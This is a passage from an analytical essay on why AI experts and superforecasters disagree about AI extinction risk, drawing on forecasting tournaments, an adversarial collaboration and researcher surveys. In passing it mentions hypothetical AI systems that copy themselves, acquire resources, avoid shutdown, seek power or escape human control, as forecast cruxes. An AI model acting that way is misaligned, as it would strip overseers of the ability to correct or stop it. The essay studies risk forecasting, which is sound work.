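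Another of Hadshar's results shows how unreliable such small samples are. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey afterwards, the median was 5%.

Both questions in the table are about timelines. Superforecasters could have come to agree on when advanced AI will arrive without agreeing any more on whether it will kill everyone. The experts expected advanced AI only 14 years earlier than superforecasters did, so the two groups had less to argue about on timing than on extinction.

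### Confirming evidence and false consensus

Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians methodically sifting through clues about the distant future. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Experts and superforecasters probably didn't have the same prior beliefs, so they may have been reasonable to keep disagreeing.

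Karger and colleagues' own explanation is that people look for confirming evidence when the facts won't soon prove them wrong. One piece of evidence is that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Similarly, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried hardly differed in their median short-run forecasts.

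But this pattern also fits a sincere and consistent view of AI. Someone who expects its abilities to grow exponentially, and to become dangerous only once they pass human level, may predict a fairly ordinary next two years and a disastrous century. Karger pointed out that it is hard to tell a flat line from the start of an exponential curve. The lack of feedback also lets people keep estimates that are too low, as well as ones that are too high. Where feedback has arrived, neither side has proved more accurate, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

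The other piece of evidence is that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. Psychologists call this mistake the false consensus effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that about 60% of other students would also agree, while those who refused guessed that about a third would.

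The strong proponents may have taken their worried colleagues and friends to be typical of experts in general. The XPT is more convincing evidence of this than an ordinary survey would be, because it rewarded participants for predicting others correctly, which gave them a reason to correct for this bias.

A false sense of consensus can also make people harder to persuade. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of AI extinction at 20% and believes most AI experts would say about 10%. She will think she is only a little more worried than her peers, and when a superforecaster tells her 0.3%, she may dismiss it as the opinion of someone who doesn't know the field. If she knew the AI experts' median was 3%, she would have a much stronger reason to ask what the others had noticed that she had missed.

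None of this shows that a close network caused the mistake, since the students with the advertising boards didn't need one to misjudge one another. The mistake seems limited to the strongest proponents, since experts as a whole were about as good as superforecasters at predicting what experts would say.

### Tired participants and team loyalty

Some participants had simpler explanations for the lack of persuasion. The tournament had 59 questions, and people had already been working for months by the time superforecasters and experts met. One participant recalled that the first team stage had required forum posts, but the mixed stage hadn't. Another had often wanted to set up calls to find the source of a disagreement, and doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects. A third gradually lost motivation because of the effort involved.

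Karger followed the discussions as they happened. He thought some were very good, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He told Rodriguez and Harris that he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure, for example by having two people who disagree talk over video.

The participant who mentioned the missing posting requirement thought other causes mattered more, including biases that led experts to overrate the risk and superforecasters to underrate it. They also wondered about "strong team identities fomenting tribal stubbornness" on both sides. The order of the stages may have encouraged this, because participants worked and agreed on arguments with their own group before they met the other one. By then, changing their minds could feel like letting the team down. The organisers could have tested this by randomly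 assigning some participants to mixed teams from the start.

### The adversarial collaboration

The later study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, addressed several of these complaints. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. The 11 concerned and 11 sceptical participants spent eight weeks on this one subject, reading background material, debating online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

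The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given very low estimates in the XPT. The researchers found the concerned participants by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community to recommend experts. They did this partly because critics had said that the XPT's experts weren't the best representatives of the case for concern.

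This was a sensible way to find good advocates, but the concerned group came through the network whose independence is in question. The people who recommended them also knew which side the recruits were supposed to argue for. The sceptics were no more representative, because the researchers chose them for their low estimates and they had already heard months of arguments without being persuaded.

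| Study | Concerned or expert median, start → end | Sceptical or superforecaster median, start → end | Ratio between them, start → end | Gap closed (in log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, extinction by 2100 | 6% → 3% | 0.5% → 0.38% | 12 → 8 | 18% |
| Adversarial collaboration, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% → 20% | 0.10% → 0.12% | 250 → 167 | 8% |

The debate had even less effect than these small changes suggest, because many participants said their changes didn't come from arguments they heard during the project. Yet the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, both at the time and in later surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this moderate evidence that the disagreement doesn't come from poor engagement or misunderstanding. It also makes it less likely that tiredness and superficial discussion were the main reasons for the XPT result, although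 people chosen for their strong disagreement may be harder to persuade than most.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this. If it happened, they said, their estimate of the long-run risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

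That would be a tenfold increase, but they thought it so unlikely that it added less than 0.01 percentage points to the change they expected (1% × 0.9 points). A question can therefore matter a great deal to people and still be unlikely to change their minds. By the participants' predictions, the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

Several answers together could have a larger effect. The researchers didn't ask about combinations, because 30 questions would produce far too many. Karger also said that he hadn't seen good data on how well people can predict their own changes of mind. So the 5% measures how stubborn people expect to be, and they may turn out to be more open to evidence than they expect.

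The groups agreed on more than their extinction estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. For very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

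Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, so they were clearly not just repeating that AI is harmless. Hadshar reports that in the XPT, too, both experts and superforecasters would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

### Loyalty to a group or confidence in one's own reasoning

We would expect outsiders to change few minds whether people were deferring to their own group or judging independently. People who defer to their group give outsiders' opinions little weight, and people who have thought the question through for themselves have probably already considered the outsiders' main objections. If a stalemate like this would happen 90% of the time under deference and 80% of the time under independent judgement, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of deference by only about 1.1.

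The two explanations differ more in what they predict within each group. People who defer to their teammates should move towards them, while people with firm independent views should stay about as spread out as before. On timelines, the superforecasters' estimates converged and the AI experts' didn't. If anything, this suggests more influence among the superforecasters, though the expert samples are tiny. The experts could also have influenced one another years earlier, at conferences or on forums. Their estimates would then have been correlated before the first stage began, and a lack of further convergence in 2022 wouldn't show that they were independent.

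A more direct clue from the adversarial collaboration is that, for both groups, one of the highly informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Eight weeks of arguments from opponents had hardly moved them, but if people like themselves changed their views, they expected to give weight to it. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that people's social groups can be important predictors of what they believe about AI risk.

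That looks like deference within a group, but people have another reason to pay attention when a peer changes her mind. The sceptics knew from the start that the concerned participants gave high estimates, so they learned nothing new from hearing those estimates again. A fellow sceptic who became worried would surprise them. She would probably have found an argument or evidence strong enough to overcome her doubts, and even someone who trusts mainly her own judgement would want to know what it was.

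A better test would compare responses to two equally surprising changes. A concerned participant could say how much she would lower her estimate if a respected concerned colleague dropped from 25% to 5%, and how much she would raise it if an equally knowledgeable sceptic went from 0.1% to 1%, which is a somewhat larger change in odds. If she responded strongly to her colleague and hardly at all to the sceptic, that would be good evidence that she gives extra weight to her own group.

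The groups may also have resisted each other's arguments because they began with different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants began with past arrivals of a more intelligent species, such as the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Shared assumptions, like shared methods, can lead people to the same mistakes without any deference.

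A reader of the report doubted that the concerned participants generally prefer long arguments. The reader thought that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point out that nothing like it has happened before. A sceptic about AI might well rely on a long theoretical argument when defending some other unusual claim.

Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side much, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. The reader also thought the superforecasters had less to lose by changing their minds, since someone who has spent a career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would find it painful to conclude that the danger was small.

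The first of these points is a reason to lower a high estimate, but its strength depends on how the superforecasters reached their verdict. Their rejection of the argument is strong evidence if nine of them each found different faults in it, but much weaker evidence if they all rejected it because they distrust any argument that predicts a sudden break with the past.

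## Superforecasters as a group with a shared outlook

The superforecasters' low estimates of AI extinction risk would be strongest as evidence if each of them had reached a low figure independently. But the Good Judgment Project, which identified them as accurate forecasters, also gave them a title, put them in teams and encouraged a particular way of thinking about the future. A company has since sold their forecasts under that title. They may therefore share errors, as the concerned experts may.

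### How the project made the group

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Entrants needed a university degree and took about two hours of tests. Most were American, and 83% were men. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project randomly assigned 2,246 of these people to twelve conditions in the first year. The conditions combined three training options (none, scenario building or probability) with four ways of working: alone, alone but seeing others' forecasts, in teams that discussed the questions, or in a market where people bet against one another.

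After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each condition, called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve. They picked new top performers in each later year. Only four of the twelve conditions included the probability training, so only 20 of the original 60 had received it during that first year. Shared training therefore can't explain why the original group was alike. Selection for accuracy and the years they then spent working together are more likely causes.

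The title "superforecaster" marks a cut-off at about the top 2% of forecasters. A 2016 Slate Star Codex review of Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* points out that any group has a top 2%, and that there is no sign of a natural gap between these people and the next best. Their skill was real, though. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected if accuracy were pure luck.

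Promotion to superforecaster changed how people worked. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question and attempted 95 questions, compared with 1.6 forecasts and 61 questions for members of ordinary teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that they were also more likely to share news with teammates and ask them questions. Mellers and colleagues thought that joining an elite team with an "exalted title" had worked like a steroid injection.

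It is unclear how much the label "superforecaster" contributed to performance, because it came with new teammates and extra effort. Before the experiment, some experts told the researchers that the label would make people conceited, while others expected it to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) still listed as an open question how well superforecasters would have done without the label. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the project had partly discovered superforecasters and partly created them.

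The superforecasters' commitment to forecasting also showed in the XPT, where far fewer of them than experts dropped out. One reader of the results suggested that a four-month forecasting tournament made sense to superforecasters because of the identity they already had, but was a strange thing for most experts to do.

The project's commercial successor, Good Judgment, recruits superforecasters for paying clients. Its paper *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) compares their forecasts with those made on the company's free public site for the same questions on the same days. The superforecasters' average error score was 0.166, 35.9% lower than the public's 0.259. The company has an interest in this result, and the comparison is not very demanding because anyone can sign up to the public site. But the earlier academic results point in the same direction.

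Good Judgment also helped to recruit superforecasters for the XPT and collected superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's six questions. Much of the evidence on superforecasters' views on AI therefore comes from people one company keeps in touch with. The XPT's organisers had ties to this group as well as to effective altruism. Tetlock, who helped create the title "superforecaster", is an author of the main paper on the tournament, and Karger told Luisa Rodriguez about his own experience as a superforecaster.

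### When teamwork helped

Tetlock and colleagues report that teams and markets improved scores by roughly 10% over people working alone, and that training improved them by about as much. Tetlock's book puts the gain for teams at 23%. The size of the gain depends heavily on when people made their forecasts, as the second-year results show. The scores are Brier scores, the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

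| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among trained forecasters, those in teams had 5% less error than those working alone in a question's first week and 33% less in its last. The corresponding reductions in the first year were about 13% and 34%. Teams evidently helped most when there was news to share and the outcome was near. A question about extinction by 2100 offers little such news, and forecasters will be in the equivalent of its first week for decades.

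Superforecasters were much better than everyone else in the first week, so their advantage didn't come only from following the news. But the questions they answered stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters regularly saw their scores and a leaderboard, so they could learn which habits worked. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's admission that there is no evidence anyone can predict anything beyond the obvious about geopolitics or the economy ten years ahead.

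The tournament was also a poor test of skill with very small probabilities. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Even if they had included rare events, the scoring would hardly have separated good forecasters from bad ones. Forecasting 4% when the right answer is 40% adds an average of 0.26 to a Brier score, while forecasting 0.4% when the right answer is 4%, also a tenfold error, adds only 0.003. People who habitually put rare events ten times too low or too high could have become superforecasters as easily as anyone else. A superforecaster's record is therefore little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

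### Foxes, hedgehogs and base rates

The idea that good forecasters are generalists predates the Good Judgment Project. In a study published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain as much as possible with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many small ones. The foxes were more accurate. Tetlock described them as "skeptical of grand schemes" and modest about their forecasting ability.

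Superforecasters who admire foxes may see the case for AI extinction as a hedgehog's argument, because it draws a conclusion about all of humanity from one theory of how intelligent systems pursue goals. They might therefore distrust it before examining the details, without copying one another. No study has measured how often this happens. Tetlock thought hedgehogs were useful because they build the detailed theories that foxes weigh against one another.

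This picture of superforecasters comes partly from superforecasters themselves. Kokotajlo found it hard to tell how much of the portrait in Tetlock's book came from data and how much from interviews. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) supports some of it, finding that the best forecasters scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reasoning, knew more about politics and treated forecasting as a skill that takes practice. One superforecaster also told Kokotajlo that their forums often appoint a "red team" to find arguments against the apparent consensus.

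The project's training encouraged a common method. The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event had happened in it. The scenario course warned them against predicting too much change. A later version of the training asked forecasters to note which of its principles they had used, and only the use of reference classes was associated with greater accuracy. Kokotajlo suspected this might be partly because questions with good reference classes are easier. Experts disagree about whether extinction has a good reference class.

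Forecasters who share a method can miss together, as happened on one of the first questions. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without incident. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about what someone would get by staying at 15%. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, scoring 1.31, equivalent to about 19%. Events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so one miss doesn't make the method bad. But the trained teams all did badly together, so adding more of them to the average would not have helped.

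Kokotajlo's case shows that the method doesn't determine the answer. In his 2019 review for AI Impacts, he recommended using base rates far more than comes naturally, and four years later he put the probability of AI doom at 70%.

### How far their information overlapped

The project's statisticians often improved the crowd's forecasts by moving the average further from 50%, which they called extremizing. The amount of extremizing needed also gave them a rough measure of how much the forecasters' evidence overlapped. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces would say 84%, so the average is too cautious. If both people had read the same article, 70% would be right. So when a group's average needs less extremizing, its members probably share more of their evidence.

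Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that forecasts from large crowds of people working alone needed a lot of extremizing, those from ordinary teams needed less, and for teams of superforecasters it was "completely unnecessary". They attribute this to superforecasters gathering a great deal of information, then sharing and discussing it widely.

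This evidence about superforecasters is the most direct evidence of dependence for either group. On these questions, a second member of the same team added little new information to the first's, though averaging the two could still cancel some random error. The measure is indirect, and one expert told Kokotajlo that the success of extremizing in the tournament had been a fluke. The measure also doesn't show that anyone copied. The superforecasters pooled evidence that each could check, much like astronomers with the same orbital data. Pooling works less well for AI extinction, where there is little decisive evidence and people mostly exchange arguments and judgements.

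Mellers and colleagues had expected training and teamwork to improve accuracy by correcting biases, and were surprised that more than half the improvement came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's forecasts. Reducing noise makes each person more reliable but doesn't remove errors they all share. The rest of the improvement came from less bias and better information, so the teams did correct some shared mistakes, but they were working on questions where mistakes were soon revealed.

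### AI as another round of hype

In the XPT, several teams argued that people in AI had a history of predicting too much progress too soon. One wrote that the predictions of AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Others mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, or advised against giving much weight to Yudkowsky because of his record. Like deference, these arguments depend more on how far to trust the people making predictions than on the technology. A forecaster who accepts them can lower an estimate without examining the latest systems.

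The team summaries can't establish what superforecasters in particular believed, because the teams were mixed by the end and the summaries seldom identify who argued what. One team argued the opposite, that progress on specific tasks had often been faster than experts predicted.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He said he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He thought this was an easy mistake for people who follow AI through the headlines, because the field had overstated its progress for decades and then, in his view, switched to understating it. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causes. He referred this person to Judea Pearl's work on the subject, which made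 the problem look solvable.

One participant, who had strong views of his own, saw little sign that either the superforecasters or the experts knew much about AI that he didn't. Another, from the opposite side of the debate, complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial grasp of machine learning.

Superforecasters also disagreed with one another about the pace of AI. In the survey after the tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, but according to Hadshar, about 26% of them put it at 50% or more. On another question, about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Some superforecasters evidently answered these two similar questions inconsistently, as did some experts. The suspicion of hype was common among superforecasters, but many didn't share it, and few can have held a precise view of when AGI would arrive.

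This suspicion of hype also can't explain most of the gap in extinction estimates. When superforecasters had to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, which removes any doubt about hype, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%.

A different argument probably did more to keep the extinction estimate low. At least seven XPT teams said that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. The question counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, and teams pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. On this argument, an AI would have little reason to hunt down people who pose no threat to it, just as humans haven't exterminated raccoons. The 5,000 threshold makes the argument easy to think of, so the teams could have reached it independently. Even so, they made only one argument between them, and it doesn't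 apply if AI takes permanent control and leaves survivors.

### Good at predicting one another

In the XPT, superforecasters predicted other participants' forecasts better than experts did, but only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. People who have discussed forecasts together for years should be good at this, regardless of how much they know about AI.

In both groups, though, participants who scored well at predicting other people's views gave lower risk estimates. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. That fifth is only about six people, but those who understood other people's views best may also have understood the risk best. Mellers and colleagues cite two studies in which the people closest to the group's combined forecast tended to be among the most accurate once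 the questions resolved.

The pattern could also arise without any difference in judgement. For example, three participants might each expect everyone else to share their own view of AI extinction.

| Own estimate, used as the prediction for both groups | Compared with the superforecasters' 0.38% | Compared with the AI experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | about right | 7.5 times too low |
| 3% | 8 times too high | right |
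| 20% | 53 times too high | 7 times too high |

The most worried participants score worst simply because both group medians were low. Strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's forecasts. If the medians had been 20% and 50%, the same tendency to assume that others share one's view would have given the most sceptical participants the worst scores. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the low estimates unless someone removes this effect.

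### What the resolved questions showed

Four of the resolved XPT questions were about AI benchmarks. On each, the superforecasters gave the actual result a lower probability than the experts did.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
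| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results favour the experts' view of AI progress, probably by a ratio close to that for a single test, which is between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the probabilities for all four would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the tests were independent, and the same advance in language models lies behind all four results. The results are still evidence that superforecasters shared an error about the pace of AI, and that experts shared a milder form of it.

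Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were more cautious and so came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

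In both fields, the superforecasters predicted less change than the experts. This looks like one general habit that hurt their accuracy where progress was fast and helped it where progress was slow. It may also help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Simply predicting no change was at least as accurate as the typical participant from either group, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Under-reaction was also a problem in the original tournament, where Tetlock and colleagues found that under-reacting to news hurt forecasters' accuracy more than over-reacting did.

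None of this vindicates either group on extinction, since participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

### Skilled forecasters with different friends

If low estimates of AI risk simply came from forecasting skill, skilled forecasters outside the Good Judgment network should give them too. Samotsvety, the team Sempere belongs to, is a useful comparison because its members are close to effective altruism and Scott Alexander singled it out for strong results after his 2023 forecasting contest.

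| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022: Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023: AGI exists | 31% | 63% | 81% |

The two groups almost agreed on the probability of AGI by the end of the century, but Samotsvety's figure for 2030 was about 30 times as high. They were answering different questions, however. The other group's question depended on Bostrom stating that AGI exists, which he might never do or might do years late. Samotsvety counted AGI as a system that could pass for human under determined questioning, even when competing against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts.

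The XPT's question about the date of advanced AI also included such a conversation test among its requirements. The typical superforecaster gave advanced AI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2035. So the wording explains part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The dates also matter, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the XPT's forecasts closed and before Samotsvety made its forecasts. But superforecasters answered the later survey between November 2022 and February 2023, and the 13% chance they gave to AGI by 2070 shows no sign of a sudden change of mind. That survey's question did set a higher bar, though, because it required AI that could replace human labour or transform the world to a similar extent.

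Members of the team have published individual estimates of the risk of extinction and comparable catastrophes. Sempere's p(doom) was about 10%, despite his doubts about the arguments. Eli Lifland, another member, gave 30% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 in his review of Carlsmith's report. Those estimates are about 26 and 79 times the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction, although "existential catastrophe" is a broader outcome. They show that someone can be good at short-run forecasting and still give a high estimate, but two people can't represent the team, let alone all forecasters close to effective altruism.

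Samotsvety's members may have joined a community that was already worried about AI because they were worried themselves, so their agreement with it doesn't show that they adopted their friends' beliefs. They had also probably read much more about AI than the typical superforecaster, and the benchmark results suggest that this helped, at least on timing.

### A common method or a common loyalty

People who use the same method often agree without copying one another. Superforecasters who each start from base rates will arrive at low estimates of extinction risk even if they have never met and feel no loyalty to the group.

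The superforecasters' estimates for other risks fit this explanation fairly well. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI, so they were willing to consider disasters. For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts' median was only about twice the superforecasters', and Hadshar notes that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

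Superforecasters' estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction were lower than nuclear experts' by a factor of about seven, and the gap with AI experts over AI extinction was almost the same. This counts against the idea that superforecasters especially resisted AI experts. They seem to have been reluctant to predict extinction by any human cause, and a shared habit of thought explains this more easily than hostility to one community does. They may have learned that habit from one another, so it doesn't rule out influence within the group.

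Superforecasters' later forecasts are also evidence that they are not simply loyal to a sceptical view of AI. In spring 2026, they gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it does, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The XPT's superforecasters had given about a 20% chance by 2050 on the question about Bostrom.

Although these studies had different participants and questions, superforecasters as a group clearly gave up much of their doubt about AI progress once the systems improved.

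The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, had already accepted that AI would become very capable, so further progress on benchmarks gives them little reason to raise their extinction estimates. Evidence that an AI system could escape human control would be more relevant.

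## Telling influence apart from selection and shared evidence

Concerned experts and superforecasters, like other people, tend to hold beliefs similar to their friends'. But a record of who knows whom and who believes what can't show whether the friendships caused the beliefs. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that three processes produce much the same patterns in such data. People may influence their friends, they may choose friends who resemble them (which sociologists call homophily), or their own traits may lead them to the same choices. Separating these processes takes strong assumptions, very good data on people's traits, or both.

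### Three histories behind one survey result

Suppose 20 of 100 students belong to a reading group on AI risk. A survey finds that 16 of the 20 members are worried about extinction, compared with 4 of the other 80 students. Three different histories could have led to this result.

| History | Members worried before the group began | Others worried before | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | Nobody changed their mind |
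| Copying | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 15 members adopted the organiser's view |
| Shared evidence | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 | The members all worked in one laboratory, where 15 became worried after testing a new AI system |

An earlier survey of the same students would show whether the members were worried before they joined. It still couldn't show whether people copied others' views or reached similar views from the same evidence.

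Even with repeated surveys, researchers can mistake selection for influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also affect their weight, so a researcher who doesn't know about them may think one friend's weight gain caused the other's. Similarly, two people who enjoy abstract arguments might meet in a reading group and both become worried about AI after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, even if they never discussed it.

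Many forum users say they defer to Ajeya Cotra, who has probably never heard of most of them. Even if her estimate helped to predict theirs much more than theirs helped to predict hers, that wouldn't establish that she had influenced them. Shalizi and Thomas show that such asymmetries can't identify causes, because they can also result from how people choose whom to follow.

Conversely, imitation alone can make a lasting trait look as if it caused a choice, as Shalizi and Thomas found in simple models. If generalists mostly befriend other generalists and copy their estimates, being a generalist will correlate with giving low estimates of AI risk, even if thinking like a generalist doesn't lead to low estimates. So copying could have produced part of the apparent link between superforecasters' style of reasoning and their low estimates.

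Other kinds of data are more informative, because copying, selection and shared evidence predict different things.

| Where to look | Copying | Selection | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the network | Much less worried | Much less worried | About as worried, if they know the same evidence |
| People who changed their minds | They change after contact with worried people | Few people change, but some join or leave | They change after new results, even if they had known the arguments for years |
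| Estimates after important news | People move towards the leaders' figures, from above as well as below | Individuals hardly move | People on both sides of the leaders' figures move the same way |

### AI researchers who don't belong to the community

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of outsiders, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses (15%) replied. The invitations offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that worried people would have no special reason to take part.

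| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

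The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. As in 2022, the median for the loss-of-control question was twice the median for the general question, though the share of respondents who answered at least 10% was only about four percentage points higher.

A median of 5% is no lower than the 3% median among the XPT's AI experts, although this survey's questions also covered disempowerment. This is evidence that substantial estimates also exist outside a small network. Selection doesn't easily explain them either. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The longer-serving respondents started before LessWrong or effective altruism existed, so neither can have drawn them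 into AI.

The regional differences are also hard to explain by copying. On the extinction questions, respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took it in North America or Europe, even though the best-known centres of the community concerned about AI risk are in California and England. Some of the Asian graduates may have moved there since. Respondents with Asian degrees also expected human-level AI about 11 years sooner than everyone else, which could explain some of their concern.

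Respondents' prior exposure to the community's arguments is harder to establish. By October 2023 they had almost certainly encountered some of them, since two widely reported open letters had appeared that spring. AI Impacts is itself based in Berkeley, Open Philanthropy paid for the survey, and the invitations linked to earlier editions. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and most of the researchers Field surveyed barely knew the community's technical vocabulary.

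Grace and colleagues also asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of those asked answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". People who think this are unlikely to have taken their estimates from people who hold those concerns. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Many respondents therefore seem to have reached a figure like Carlsmith's without sharing his reasons, since power-seeking is central to his argument.

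Researchers who had thought more about the subject were more worried on some questions. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. On the broader question about long-run effects, both groups' median was 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that concern may be what makes people think about the subject in the first place. (Their preprint also has a table with a much larger difference, in which 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. This can't be right, because it would leave almost nobody else among the 38% of all respondents who gave 10% or more.)

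The respondents who had hardly thought about AI risk were the least likely to have absorbed the community's views, but they also had the least to base an estimate on. Any search for outsiders has this problem, because someone who has studied the question enough to be worth asking has usually read what concerned experts wrote about it.

The XPT's specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks are a partial exception, because they knew a good deal about catastrophes but worked in fields other than AI. In the journal version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give these specialists' median for AI extinction as 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 4%. That is much closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. However, the specialists had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk and had spent months in teams with AI experts.

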